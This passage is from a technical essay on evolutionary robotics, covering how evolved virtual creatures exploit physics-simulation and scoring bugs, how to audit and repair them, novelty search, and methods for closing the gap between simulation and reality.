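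The adversarial auditor, one of four, reads the code and tries to produce impossible motion, sudden gains in energy or meaningless numbers, using only commands that the simulated robot could legally receive. It found a real defect in about three quarters of the 25 simulations. In a football simulation, a ball that had been pushed into the turf shot out at high speed without the robot touching it. In a kitchen simulation, the sauce stayed floating at counter height when the robot lowered the bowl past the counter's edge. The builder repaired each defect and then repeated the auditor's attack to check the repair.

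The rate is high partly because the agents were testing new simulations with specially written physics for turf, sauce and molten steel, so it is a poor guide to the rate in a mature engine. Even if an attack finds no defects, some may remain. To use the method for virtual creatures, an experimenter would have to let the adversary choose bodies as well as movements, because many exploits in evolved creatures depend on an odd shape.

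The agents tested the scoring rules separately on situations where the correct score was obvious. In a barcode-scanning task, an untouched shelf scored higher than a partly scanned one. An experimenter could test a fitness function the same way before the first generation, using a tower that stands still, a pole that topples and a swimmer that pushes once. The test takes seconds and checks for loopholes that an attack on the physics would miss.

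### Every creature or only the champions

Suppose a full check on one creature consists of one trial with half the usual time step, one with a quarter of the time step, 20 with altered starting conditions and one that lasts ten times as long. Together they take 2 + 4 + 20 + 10 = 36 times the computation of an ordinary trial. Checking the champion of each of Sims's 100 generations would add the equivalent of 3,600 trials to his 30,000, or 12 per cent. Checking every creature would make the run 37 times as long.

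Chaumont and Adami faced the same choice. An ordinary evaluation took about five seconds, and a map of 112 food positions took about two minutes. A much finer map took about four hours, so making one for each of the 200 creatures in their population would have taken more than a month per generation. They gave every creature only a quick validity test, which rejected bodies with a single block, bodies whose parts overlapped at the first time step, controllers with no connection to the sensors or motors, and creatures likely to make the physics unstable.

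Logging every creature in a population in detail can also take too much computing time. SimuGuard added 7.5 to 11.6 ms to each step in one simulator. At 250 steps a second, this would add between six and ten days of computing to 30,000 ten-second trials. Recording only each creature's highest speed, deepest penetration and energy totals should take far less time.

Checking only the champion at the end of a run takes the least work, but an exploit can take over a population within a few generations and waste the whole run. Checking each generation's champion gives an earlier warning but can miss exploits among the other survivors, which also breed. Checking a random sample of survivors helps catch these. If six of 60 survivors use an exploit and the experimenter checks ten at random, the sample has about a 68 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. If the exploit stays equally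 common and the experimenter checks a new sample of ten in each of three generations, the chance rises to about 97 per cent.

Once the program removes creatures that fail a check, the check becomes part of the score. If the check rejects any creature with more than 5 J of unexplained energy, selection will favour creatures that gain 4.9 J. The experimenter should therefore use at least one check, such as the trial in another engine, only on the finished champions.

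## Choosing a repair

An experimenter who knows that a champion's score is false can change the physics, the fitness function, the starting conditions, the bodies and controllers that a genotype may produce, or the method of selection. The table lists the main exploits and their repairs.

| Exploit | What changes | Repair | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkers that fall over | Start | Let the creature settle before scoring | Extra simulated time; a stable tower can still tip itself over |
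| Creatures that fall onto the cube | Start | Start them under a sloping plane | Handicaps tall bodies; falling while reaching still works |
| Poles that flip a foot into the air | Score | Use Sims's rule, the height of whichever part is lowest | Nobody reports testing it on these creatures |
| One-push swimmers | Score | Give later speed more weight | Populations still get stuck fairly often |
| Creatures that unfold | Score | Measure the part that moved least | One-push swimmers still score; results unreported |
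| Cannibal colonies | Physics | Take a newborn's energy from its parents | Every birth costs the parents energy |
| Twitching swimmers | Physics | Probably a better integrator | More force calculations |
| Jumpers that knock their parts together | Physics | Correct the collision code | Programming time |
| Wall-climbing robots | Physics | Correct the game engine's bug | Programming time |
| Vibrating voxel robots | Physics and bodies | Shorter time steps, more ground damping, larger minimum size | More computing, weaker bounces, no very small robots |
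| Exploding creatures | Selection | End the trial after too many solver warnings | Also removes some fast, legitimate creatures |

Correcting the physics is usually the best answer to a physics error, because it removes the false advantage without ruling out any design.

Changing how the simulation starts is easy, but a creature can still use a muscle to make itself fall once scoring begins. In *Improving Evolvability of Morphologies and Controllers of Developmental Soft-Bodied Robots* (2015), two-dimensional robots grew from a single cell, and the simulator waited until each body had almost stopped moving before it switched on the muscles. One run still produced a tall robot that expanded a muscle at its side and fell over.

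One version of the same experiment limited the controller to making every cell of the body swell and shrink in a regular rhythm, so a robot could not push once and stop. All 80 runs with this controller produced repeated movement. However, such a robot can't respond to its surroundings, and the researchers recommend a more flexible controller for tasks such as avoiding obstacles.

### Penalties that a creature can outrun

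A penalty is quick to add, but it works only if it outweighs the benefit of the exploit. Subtracting 100 points for a fall fails if a creature can gain 200 by exploding as it falls. Multiplying the score by zero is safer, since no distance can make up for it. The experiment with the growing robots gave a score of zero to any robot that had fewer than eight cells, hit the limit on body size while growing, or never settled. A robot whose growth created too many cells kept a tenth of its score, so it could still win by travelling more than ten times as far as its rivals.

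Penalising an exploit is a poor substitute for correcting the physics. Suppose a creature gains 2 m of distance for every centimetre its feet sink into the ground. If the penalty is 1 m per centimetre, selection still favours creatures whose feet sink deeper. If it is 3 m per centimetre, the exploit no longer improves a creature's score, but an ordinary walker whose feet sink by half a centimetre is penalised 1.5 m for an error in the physics engine. The experimenter also has to know the gain in advance, and evolution may increase it later.

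### A procedure

1. Reproduce the exploit from the saved genotype, seed and settings. Without a repeatable case, nobody can tell whether the repair worked.
2. Identify the cause. If the creature would keep its score under perfect physics, look at the fitness function and the start. If it would not, change one physics setting at a time until the advantage disappears.
3. Make the narrowest repair that removes the cause.
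4. Rerun the experiment from a fresh random population.
5. Check the new champions for a replacement exploit.

A repair is narrow if it changes the scores of few legitimate creatures, however much code it takes. A ban on creatures over 2 m tall takes one line and stops the worst falls, but it also removes every tall walker. Scoring a small collection of legitimate creatures before and after each repair helps show whether the repair is narrow. Their scores should stay about the same, and the exploit should lose its advantage.

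Starting again matters because the old population descends from creatures that used the exploit. After many generations of selection for falling, nearly every creature is a tall, rigid pole. A relaxation phase takes away their scores, but their offspring are still poles, which are a bad starting point for evolving a walker. If the program also carries over the survivors' old scores, they will keep breeding as they did before the repair.

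An incomplete repair makes this worse. In the earlier example of a limb in water, twitches faster than 4.4 swings a second still gained energy even with the shorter time step. A population that already twitches six times a second would hardly be affected, but a new population that paddles once a second would first have to evolve through all the speeds at which twitching no longer gains energy.

After a repair, evolution can sometimes continue from the old creatures. Sims put an evolved water snake on land, and its descendants evolved to crawl. But the snake's body suited the new task, and a body shaped by an exploit may suit nothing else. If starting over would take too much computing, the experimenter can return to a generation saved before the exploit appeared, though some of its creatures may already show early signs of it.

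One clean rerun proves little if the exploit was rare. If it used to appear in one run out of ten, five reruns would all be free of it 59 per cent of the time even if the repair did nothing. It takes 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Taylor and Massey needed four to eight hours for a run on one PC, so 29 runs would have taken five to ten days. Running the old exploit through the repaired simulator takes seconds and is a better test of whether that trick still works, so reruns are mainly useful for finding new exploits.

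Repairs often lead to new exploits. Krčah's second rule for scoring jumps stopped motionless towers but let in the flipping poles. Lehman and colleagues describe a longer series of repairs and exploits in a population of self-copying programs. Charles Ofria, who ran the experiment, wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Programs then evolved that stopped copying whenever they received the inputs used in the test. Ofria changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, and programs evolved that did the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed. He finally succeeded by measuring copying rates in the environment where the programs bred, instead of in a separate test. He tracked these rates along each line of descent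 and removed any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

### Evolution as a debugger

In 1994 Sims doubted that evolution was a practical way to debug a physics program. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, later wrote that exploits "can enable efficient debugging" of simulations.

A case from 1997 supports the more optimistic view. Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected to wait many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. He could find no fault in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the simulator, where a very large braking force could overflow the computer's number format and count as zero. According to Lehman and colleagues, the experience led to ideas about using evolution to test software, which others later recognised as important early work in search-based software engineering.

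In another case from the same anthology, William Punch and a group of physicists were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their program put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their energy model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

Evolution is a limited way to find bugs in a simulator. It reveals only errors that raise the score, so a bug that drains energy from a good gait stays hidden because creatures with that gait die out. A population also tends to converge on one way of moving, so finding each further bug may take another run. A simulated pendulum can show within seconds that an integrator creates energy, and Sims was right that nobody should rely on evolution to find errors that such simple tests would catch. The exploits that still turn up are useful because each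 provides a test case for a fault that the tests missed. An experimenter who wants evolution to find bugs should probably reward unexplained energy directly, so that selection favours creatures that gain it even if they don't turn it into travel.

### Do detailed rules defeat the purpose?

Taylor and Massey object that long scoring rules hand design work back to the person. This objection is strongest against rules that prescribe a method, such as a reward for holding the head high, which already contains part of the answer. It is much weaker against rules that describe the result more accurately. Sims's jumping rule is as short as Krčah's and doesn't specify how to jump, yet it excludes the flipping poles. Repairs to the physics add nothing to the description of the creature.

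The team behind the growing robots shared Taylor and Massey's worry that each restriction makes an unexpected design less likely. They still needed several penalties and a settling phase, and they gave the flexible controller a small bonus for moving the muscles. In *Novelty Search for Soft Robotic Space Exploration*, Methenitis, Hennes and colleagues add that hand-written penalties depend on what the designer knows and may not carry over to another planet's gravity.

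Taylor and Massey considered their goal "at least partially fulfilled" because simple rules sometimes worked, though they accepted that a more specific rule improves the odds in any one run. Simple rules can be good enough when a person checks the results. If one run in four produces a real swimmer, a person can discard the failures and get a swimmer in four runs on average, without writing a more specific rule. This doesn't work for a study that compares hundreds of runs by their scores.

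People can also do the selecting. Sims suggested having the user pick favorites among the winners of several finished runs and start new runs from them, and Taylor and Massey mention a system by Thomas Ray in which a user's taste guided evolution throughout. But nobody can watch every trial in a run, and taste can even favor exploits. Taylor and Massey continued the runs that were evolving "interesting or unusual" creatures, and creatures that exploit a bug are often both.

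### Novelty search

Novelty search changes how creatures are selected. It breeds those that differ most from earlier ones, regardless of how well they perform.

The experimenter first chooses a description of each creature, such as the place where it ends up. The program then compares a new creature, *x*, with the current population and with an archive of earlier creatures. It finds the *k* most similar ones and averages their distances from *x*:

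novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [distance to 1st nearest + … + distance to *k*th nearest].

If *k* is 15, a creature that stops where many others have stopped might have 15 neighbours within a few centimetres and a novelty of 0.05 m, while one that stops in an empty region might have a novelty of 1.5 m.

Novelty search can help a population of one-push swimmers evolve repeated strokes. Suppose most of them end up 3.9 m from the start, and a mutant makes a clumsy second stroke that pulls it back to 2.5 m. Selection for distance would eliminate the mutant. Under novelty search, it breeds if few others have stopped near 2.5 m, and its descendants may improve the stroke. One-push swimmers can also count as novel by stopping at different distances, but once they have filled the range a single push can reach, only swimmers that keep pushing can get anywhere new.

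*Improving Evolvability of Morphologies and Controllers of Developmental Soft-Bodied Robots* tested this by running novelty search and ordinary distance selection 20 times each on four combinations of task and controller. With the flexible controller, distance selection failed twice in 40 runs, producing the falling robot described above and a swimmer that contracted once and coasted. Novelty search produced no such failures in 40 runs. The difference could be chance, because if both methods were equally prone to these failures, both would come from distance selection about a quarter of the time.

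The results for distance travelled are firmer. Novelty search found good robots sooner in all four comparisons. After 2,000 generations, it was clearly ahead only for swimmers with the rhythmic controller, and the two best swimmers with the flexible controller came from distance selection. Among the rhythmic swimmers, novelty search produced robots that headed in every direction, while distance selection concentrated on one direction.

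Krčah (2010), in *Solving deceptive tasks in robot body-brain co-evolution by searching for behavioral novelty*, found that novelty search had a large advantage when robots had to get past a barrier, where heading straight for the goal leaves them stuck. It had no advantage in swimming, which he attributed to the large, unconstrained range of possible behaviours. The growing robots swam in only two dimensions, which may be why novelty search helped them.

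The success of novelty search depends heavily on how a robot's behaviour is described. In 2015, Methenitis and colleagues tried ten descriptions on voxel robots in VoxCad, including the robot's path, its pace, its kinetic energy and the number of voxels touching the ground. The path over the ground worked best. They rotated the paths to a common direction so that the same walk in a different direction didn't count as new. The number of voxels touching the ground worked worst, because it can be the same for a robot that hops on the spot and one that hops forward. With the path as the description, novelty search matched or beat selection for distance at every strength of gravity they tested, from the Moon's to Jupiter's. On the largest grid, its average lead was a little over one body length, and the best robot from either method travelled about 14 body lengths.

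Researchers using novelty search got still better results by copying the robots that had travelled farthest into the next generation without changing them. Otherwise, the search can lose a good walker once its relatives have taken similar paths, because its own path no longer counts as novel. But the copying also preserves robots that travel far by exploiting the simulation.

### Competing only with similar bodies

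If the description covers only the body, novelty search does not favour creatures that move. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, therefore gave each creature two scores, one for how unusual its body was and one for how many of its 15 nearest neighbours in body type it outran. They used Krčah's simulation system and compared bodies by height, mass and number of active joints, scaled so that half a metre of height, one kilogram of mass and one joint counted equally.

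The program kept the scores for speed and body rarity separate, and a third goal protected unusual genotypes. It preferred one creature to another only if the first was at least as good on every goal and better on at least one, so a slow creature with a rare body and a fast one with a common body could both survive. A tall hopper then competed on speed with other tall creatures rather than with crab-like ones.

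Lehman and Stanley compared four methods, running each 15 times for 500 generations with a population of 1,000 creatures. Selecting only for novel body shapes produced varied creatures that barely moved. Selecting only for distance usually ended with one body plan. Combining novelty with ordinary competition for distance produced the fastest creatures, but typical runs still converged on one body plan. Local competition made the best use of the range of bodies, and a typical run ended with worm-like creatures, one-legged hoppers and four-legged walkers together. Its fastest creatures were about as fast as those selected only for distance, but slower than those from novelty with ordinary competition.

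Making creatures compete only against others with similar bodies keeps one trick from spreading through the whole population, provided the trick depends on the body. If only very small robots can vibrate across the ground, they beat only other small robots, and large walkers survive. A trick that works in any body can still spread to all of them. Rewarding unusual height also keeps producing tall creatures, and without a relaxation phase, those that fall over may score best among them.

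### Why diversity can still reward a physics error

Novelty search doesn't check whether a movement is possible. If ordinary creatures end up within 3 m of the start and a collision error throws one 40 m, its nearest neighbours are at least 37 m away and it gets by far the highest novelty in the population. The reward fades if every such creature lands in the same spot, because the archive fills up there, but an error that scatters creatures over a wide area can keep producing high novelty for a long time. If the search describes behaviour by its kinetic energy, spurious energy would count directly as novelty. Published cases in virtual creatures are hard to find. None of these experiments reports one, but none describes an energy audit either.

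Later methods have the same gap. *Quality Diversity* reviews algorithms of that name, which look for many different solutions and improve each kind separately. They include local competition and MAP-Elites, which divides the range of descriptions into cells and keeps the best creature found in each. Wang and colleagues count quality-diversity search among the recent advances in designing bodies and controllers together. A search of this kind produced the flying machines evolved in Minecraft, and the researchers still had to allow for machines that scored by shuffling back and forth. *Fusing novelty and surprise for evolving robot morphologies* tests, on soft robots, a search that rewards surprise as well as novelty. Surprise here means behaviour that departs from what the recent trend predicts, so a robot that suddenly exploits a bug would score very well on it.

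Diversity-based selection needs the same physical checks as any other kind, applied before a creature enters the archive or takes over a cell. Otherwise, a creature that exploits the simulation can stay there for the rest of the run because legitimate creatures of its type can't beat its score.

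## Designing a simulation whose results survive in reality

A creature can pass every check in a simulator and still fail once somebody builds it. Roboticists usually measure the reality gap as a loss of performance, such as the difference between simulated and physical speed. An experimenter who has to choose which designs to build can also treat it as a probability:

reality gap = P(design fails physically | design passed in simulation).

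How often controllers fail in reality depends on what counts as failure. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) counts a controller as a success if it reliably performs its task on the real robot, even if the robot moves differently than it did in simulation.

### Four causes

Numerical error affects even robots that don't exploit it. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) rebuilt the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, in the simulator PyBullet. The collision code added a margin of about 1 mm around each 20 mm wheel, so the robot drove 5 per cent too fast. Montes-Gonzalez shrank the wheels' collision shape to 19 mm before evolving any controllers, then checked the speed against another simulator.

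Wrong parameters are a separate problem. The equations may be sound while the number for friction, mass or motor strength is not.

Missing effects are harder to repair, because no choice of parameter values makes up for them. In *Iterative Product Engineering*, Frutiger, Bongard and Iida describe a robot that swings along a rope by its arms. Their simulation used a perfectly stiff bar, while the real rope was flexible. Friction was also much higher in reality, so the robot had to swing harder to free its claws, which it could do because the simulated robot had mostly used only 10 to 20 per cent of its motors' strength. The real robot worked, with a controller that the researchers had rewritten by hand from the evolved pattern, but one error had partly made up for another. A working robot therefore doesn't prove that its simulation was accurate.

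The last cause is manufacturing variation. Two copies of one design differ slightly in weight, motor strength and sensor response, so even a perfect simulation of the design matches neither copy exactly.

Each cause needs its own remedy. Measuring the real floor corrects a wrong friction value but doesn't make a stiff bar bend.

### Why search makes the gap worse

A simulator that is accurate on average can still be wrong about most of the designs that evolution selects. Suppose it classifies 99 per cent of designs correctly, and only 10 designs in 10,000 would work in reality. About 10 good designs pass, but so do about 100 of the 9,990 bad ones, so roughly 91 per cent of the designs that pass will fail when built.

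Choosing the highest score adds to the problem. Suppose the real speeds of random designs and the simulator's errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 cm/s, and the errors average zero. The best of 10,000 simulated speeds will typically be about 5.4 cm/s above the average, and half of that lead will be error. Evolution can produce a larger error than this random sampling, because offspring inherit whatever caused the error and mutations can enlarge it.

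In *Robots Need Some Education* (2025), van Diggelen reports how the gap between simulation and reality changes during evolution. The researchers built six robots from printed modules and evolved walking controllers for each in simulation, with 31 runs per robot. Every tenth generation, they took the best controller from each run and tested the median one on the real robot. On three robots, physical speed kept up with simulated speed at first and fell behind around generation 50. On two others, physical speed hardly changed as simulated speed improved.

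The gap tended to grow over the generations on all six robots, but the trend was weak on four of them. The best controller from all 31 runs lost no more speed than the median ones. Van Diggelen takes this as a sign that overfitting was not the cause, but an error shared by every run would also fit the result. Two of the robots had learned to slide along the floor by exploiting the simulated contact, and if all the runs found the same slide, the median controller would lose about as much speed as the best.

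### How much noise to add

Without noise, a simulated sensor always gives the same reading in the same place, which no real sensor does. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise a simulation needs. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors, and evolved only its controller, a small neural network. They measured how the real motors and sensors responded and fitted the simulation's equations to the measurements.

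One set of controllers had to cover ground in a small arena without hitting anything, and another had to drive towards a desk lamp. For each task, the researchers did five runs with no noise, five with the amount they had measured on the real robot, and five with double that amount. They then ran the evolved controllers on the robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Simulated noise | Average match when avoiding obstacles (out of 10) | Average match when seeking light (out of 10) |
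|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

No controller that evolved with the measured noise scored below 6. Four of the ten that evolved without noise scored 5 or less, as did two of the ten that evolved with double noise. The averages are rough because the groups were small and the researchers did the scoring themselves. The individual failures are better evidence, because Jakobi and colleagues could explain them.

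One controller from the noiseless simulation turned exactly 90 degrees each time and circled the arena forever. It was blind on one side, which didn't matter in simulation because it never left its route. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off the route and hit things.

Too much noise caused a different problem, because evolved controllers could come to rely on it. One light-seeking robot used two sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to register. In simulation, the doubled noise kept pushing their readings over the threshold, so the robot drove forwards. In reality, the readings rarely crossed the threshold, and the robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the wall, scoring 2 out of 10.

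The Khepera is also easy to simulate because it is small, rolls on accurate motors and has no legs to slip. Jakobi and colleagues note that many other robots would probably be far harder to simulate accurately.

### Minimal simulations

The doubled noise was a problem because it was present in every trial, so controllers could evolve to depend on it. Jakobi's 1997 method adds realistic noise within each trial and also varies the simulation from one trial to the next.

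The experimenter lists the few physical effects that the behaviour should rely on, which Jakobi calls the base set. The program models these, perhaps crudely, and varies them slightly between trials, by about as much as the model might be wrong. The other features that the program needs to run, which have no counterpart in reality, are "implementation aspects", and the program varies them so widely that no controller can score well by using them. A controller that succeeds in every trial should depend only on the base set and tolerate errors in how it is modelled.

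Jakobi's example is a memory task. A Khepera drives up the stem of a T-shaped maze and passes a light on its left or right. At the junction, it has to turn towards the side where the light was.

The robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in the T-maze they detect only a straight corridor. Jakobi simulated one corridor instead of the whole maze. When the robot reached the end, the program lifted it out, turned it 90 degrees and put it in the middle of a second corridor. The robot now had a wall in front of it and free space on both sides, as at a real junction, but it also had a solid wall behind it, where the real maze has an opening.

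That wall was an implementation aspect. In some trials, the sensors facing it returned high values, in others low or random ones, so a controller that used them to steer would often fail. The program also varied the following between trials:

- the width of the corridors, from 13 to 23 cm
- the length of the first corridor, from 40 to 60 cm
- the length of the lit section, from 2 to 12 cm
- the robot's starting direction, by up to 22.5 degrees either way
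- the response of the sensors and the speed of each wheel, by smaller amounts.

Each controller had ten trials, and its score was the average distance travelled plus a large bonus for each correct turn. The simulation took about 300 lines of code. A run of around 1,000 generations simulated 17 months of driving in four hours.

Jakobi then tested one evolved controller on the real robot 60 times, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. It turned the right way every time, although the narrowest corridor was outside the simulated range. A controller that failed one trial in 20 on average would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 60 times in a row. The result is strong evidence that this controller works reliably in this kind of maze, but other controllers evolved in the same simulation might not transfer as well.

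The same idea could help stop evolved creatures from exploiting contact errors. An experimenter could treat deep penetration as an implementation aspect and vary the response between trials, so that the ground pushes a buried foot out hard in one trial, gently in the next and not at all in a third. A voxel robot that vibrated its way across the floor would then score well in only some trials.

Legs make it harder to decide what to model. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi evolved controllers for a robot with eight legs and 16 motors. He left out what happens when legs clash or the belly drags, because a robot that walks well does neither. The program added up the movement of the legs on each side, giving higher legs less weight. Even a leg in the air pushed the robot a little, which is physically wrong. But the fastest way to move was still to raise the legs that were swinging forwards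 and push with the others, as in real walking. Small penalties discouraged unstable postures and dragging.

Here Jakobi found no need to vary the physics between trials. He reports that the evolved controllers walked well on the real robot, but gives no measurements. He also concedes that for many robots nobody will know in advance which physics successful behaviour will involve. This is usually the case when evolution designs the body too, because the experimenter can't tell which effects matter for a gait before seeing the legs.

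### Allowing only predictable motion

An experimenter who can't predict the gait can still restrict evolution to motion that the simulator handles well. Lipson and Pollack did this in the GOLEM (Genetically Organized Lifelike Electro Mechanics) project, described in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000). Their robots had no sensors and consisted of bars, ball joints, motors that changed a bar's length, and artificial neurons that drove the motors. Evolution started with 200 empty designs, and each design's score was the distance its centre of mass moved in 12 cycles of its controller.

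GOLEM's simulator left out momentum and treated motion as quasi-static, meaning that the robot is balanced at every moment. It changed the length of a motorised bar by no more than 1 cm at a time, then looked for a position in which the robot would stay at rest. To find one, it adjusted the joints step by step to reduce the sum of the elastic energy in the bars, the energy due to height and a penalty for penetration.

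The twitching swimmers' exploit could not arise because a limb can't gain speed from an integrator that never calculates speed. A creature also couldn't push once and coast. A tall design could presumably still gain distance by toppling, because the fallen position has less energy.

Lipson and Pollack printed three of the winning robots in plastic, snapped in motors and ran the evolved controllers. The printed robots were smaller than the simulated ones, so the table gives the physical distances both as measured and adjusted for scale.

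| Robot | Simulated distance | Physical distance, adjusted | Physical distance, measured | Adjusted distance as a share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | 35 cm | almost 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 18 cm | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 15 cm | 27% |

The robot with the lowest simulated score went farthest in reality, and the one with the highest score lost the largest share of its distance. Three robots are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if the search had favoured designs that benefited from errors in the simulation. Leaving out momentum had removed one source of error, but Lipson and Pollack attribute the shortfall mainly to another, unrealistic simulated friction, which meant that the real robots' limbs slipped.

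All three robots moved by the same mechanism as in simulation, but two of them covered less than half their simulated distance. Whether those two failed depends on whether success is judged by mechanism or by distance.

The restriction also rules out running, jumping and swinging. Frutiger and colleagues, whose own rope-swinging robot depended on momentum, make this point about GOLEM. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 review, recommends hardware that is easy to model and suggests limiting a robot to less dynamic movements at first.

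Some designs are also impossible or awkward to make. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024) filtered its evolved designs for the ones that were easiest to manufacture. The researchers printed one of these and fitted it with metal springs that produce force as they heat and cool. Early projects rarely built their designs. Of the first five projects in that paper's list of evolved bodies, dating from 1994 to 2003, only GOLEM did.

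Van Diggelen's tests suggest that a less drastic restriction, a rule that favours stepping over sliding, might help. The two robots with the smallest gaps, about 1 cm/s, walked on four limbs, and their gaps were smaller when they stepped than when they slid. The other four robots had gaps of 1.8 to 2.3 cm/s. However, six robots is a small sample.

Van Diggelen reran the evolution of bodies and controllers with a penalty for gaits that seemed likely to transfer badly. Oddly, the formula as printed penalises vertical movement, which is needed for stepping but not for sliding, and gives a score of zero to any robot whose vertical speed exceeds 4 cm/s. The new population shifted towards body shapes with a smaller predicted gap between simulation and reality, but the prediction was based on the same six robots, not on tests of the new ones.

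### Varying friction, mass and motor strength

GOLEM's robots might have done better if evolution had tested them on several kinds of floor. Roboticists now do this routinely when they train controllers, under the name domain randomization. The program draws physical parameters such as friction, mass and motor strength at random for each trial and looks for the controller with the best average score. *Physical AI* writes the quantity to maximise as

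E[*J*(*π*; *ξ*)],

where *π* is the controller, *ξ* is the set of physical parameters drawn for a trial, *J* is the score and E stands for the average over the draws. This is close to the way Jakobi varied his base set.

In this invented example, varying the friction changes which design wins. One creature slides its limbs in a way that suits a friction coefficient of 0.6, and the other takes slower steps. The table shows how far each travels in ten seconds.

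| Friction coefficient | Tuned slider | Slower stepper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 m | 5 m |
| 0.5 | 4 m | 6 m |
| 0.6 | 10 m | 6 m |
| 0.7 | 5 m | 6 m |
| 0.8 | 2 m | 5 m |
| **Average** | **4.4 m** | **5.6 m** |

If friction were fixed at 0.6 in the simulator, selection would favour the slider, which travels 10 m to the stepper's 6 m. The stepper does better across the range of friction values. If a physical robot has to cover at least 4 m, and each of the five friction values is equally likely to be the true one, the slider has a 40 per cent chance of failing and the stepper has none.

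An average can still reward an exploit. If a physics error threw the slider 60 m at a friction of 0.6, its average would rise to 14.4 m and it would win, even though it still failed on the same two floors. Scoring each creature by its worst trial, or by the number of trials it passes, would avoid this. Neither rule would help against an error that occurs at every value of friction, such as the Euler method's energy gain.

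Random draws can also reward luck, since a creature that gets five easy floors will beat a better one that gets five hard ones. Montes-Gonzalez avoided a similar problem with random starting positions by giving every controller in a generation the same six trials and changing them for the next generation. An experimenter can do the same with friction, though testing a creature on five floors still takes five times as much computing as testing it on one.

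If the range of values is too narrow, it may not include the real floor, but Jakobi warned that with too much variation no reliable controller will evolve. Some current ranges are very wide. *M3imic* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to copy movements, varies the friction coefficient from 0.1 to 1.6, shifts the base's centre of mass by up to 10 cm and gives the robot random pushes. *Physical AI* describes an automatic method that starts with a narrow range and widens it each time the controller performs well enough.

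### Bodies and controllers designed together

Most experience with transferring results from simulation to reality comes from robots whose bodies were already fixed. According to *House of Dextra* (2025), which designs robot hands together with their controllers, most such joint design has stayed in simulation because the controller and the body both have to work in reality, and the body has to be manufacturable.

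*Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) first trains one controller to work with many different four-legged bodies. During this training, it randomly varies body weight, friction and motor control settings within ranges that the researchers chose from tests on a real robot. It then switches the randomization off and uses that controller to compare candidate bodies, so that differences in performance come from the bodies rather than from chance.

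Testing every body on the same floor makes the comparison fair, but it could pick the slider tuned to that floor's friction. The controller has learned to cope with many floors, but the program tests each body on only one. Giving every body the same set of 20 floors would be just as fair and would show which bodies depend on a particular friction value, though that step would take about 20 times as much computing.

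Randomizing a simulator's parameters can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out. *Morphology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Tensegrity Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes a robot made of three rigid bars held together by tension. Its controllers moved it forwards and turned it both ways without further training on the hardware, but it performed less well than in simulation. The researchers attribute this partly to delays in sensing and movement that the simulator didn't fully capture, and varying friction would not have prepared a controller for those delays.

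*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) aims to prepare controllers for unknown effects by disturbing the forces at the joints during training, in ways that depend on what the robot is doing. The researchers report that these controllers coped better with extra joint stiffness and soft ground, neither of which was part of the training, and did no worse under normal conditions. They ran these tests in simulators, on a humanoid with a fixed body.

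Wang and colleagues warn that even a minor change to a body can make its trained controller useless, and *Time to Play* (2025) notes that learned behaviour is fragile when the body changes. If so, a limb printed 2 mm short could matter as much as a slippery floor. Experimenters can also vary the body's dimensions between trials, within the printer's likely error. Direct comparisons of robots whose bodies and controllers were designed together, with and without any of this randomization, are hard to find.

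## Using physical tests to correct the search

Noise, minimal simulations and varied friction prepare a design for reality in advance. An experimenter can also test a few designs on real hardware during the search and use the results to steer the rest of it. A search needs thousands of trials, but a person with one robot may manage ten in an afternoon, so each real trial has to improve the program's predictions about untested designs.

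### Predicting which gaits will transfer

In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) describe a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two numbers. Its eight motors swung back and forth once a second. One number set the posture they swung around, and the other set how far they swung. A gait's score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

The researchers first evolved gaits in the Bullet engine and tested the best ones on the robot. Over ten runs, the average distance fell from 1,294 mm in simulation to 411 mm in reality. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some gaits must have worked fairly well while others hardly moved the robot. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to slipping feet and unstable gaits, which the simulator modeled poorly.

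The researchers could map the whole range of gaits because only two numbers varied. They ran 5,500 trials on the real robot, which took more than 15 hours of walking, and another 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one. But the two maps matched in one region, where many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as gaits tuned by hand. The simulator was therefore accurate for some good gaits, but the search had no way to identify which ones.

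The transferability approach estimates this from a few real trials:

1. Evolve a population of 40 gaits in simulation.
2. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the others on the robot.
3. Measure how far the robot's real path departs from its simulated path.
4. Use all the mismatches measured so far to estimate the mismatch of every untested gait.
5. Select for two goals at once, a long simulated distance and a small estimated mismatch.

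After 200 generations, the experimenter takes the gaits whose estimated match between simulation and reality is good enough, and picks the one that travels farthest in simulation. The search uses about ten real trials to guide roughly 8,000 simulated ones.

The estimate in step 4 is an average in which similar gaits count for more. In a common version of the formula,

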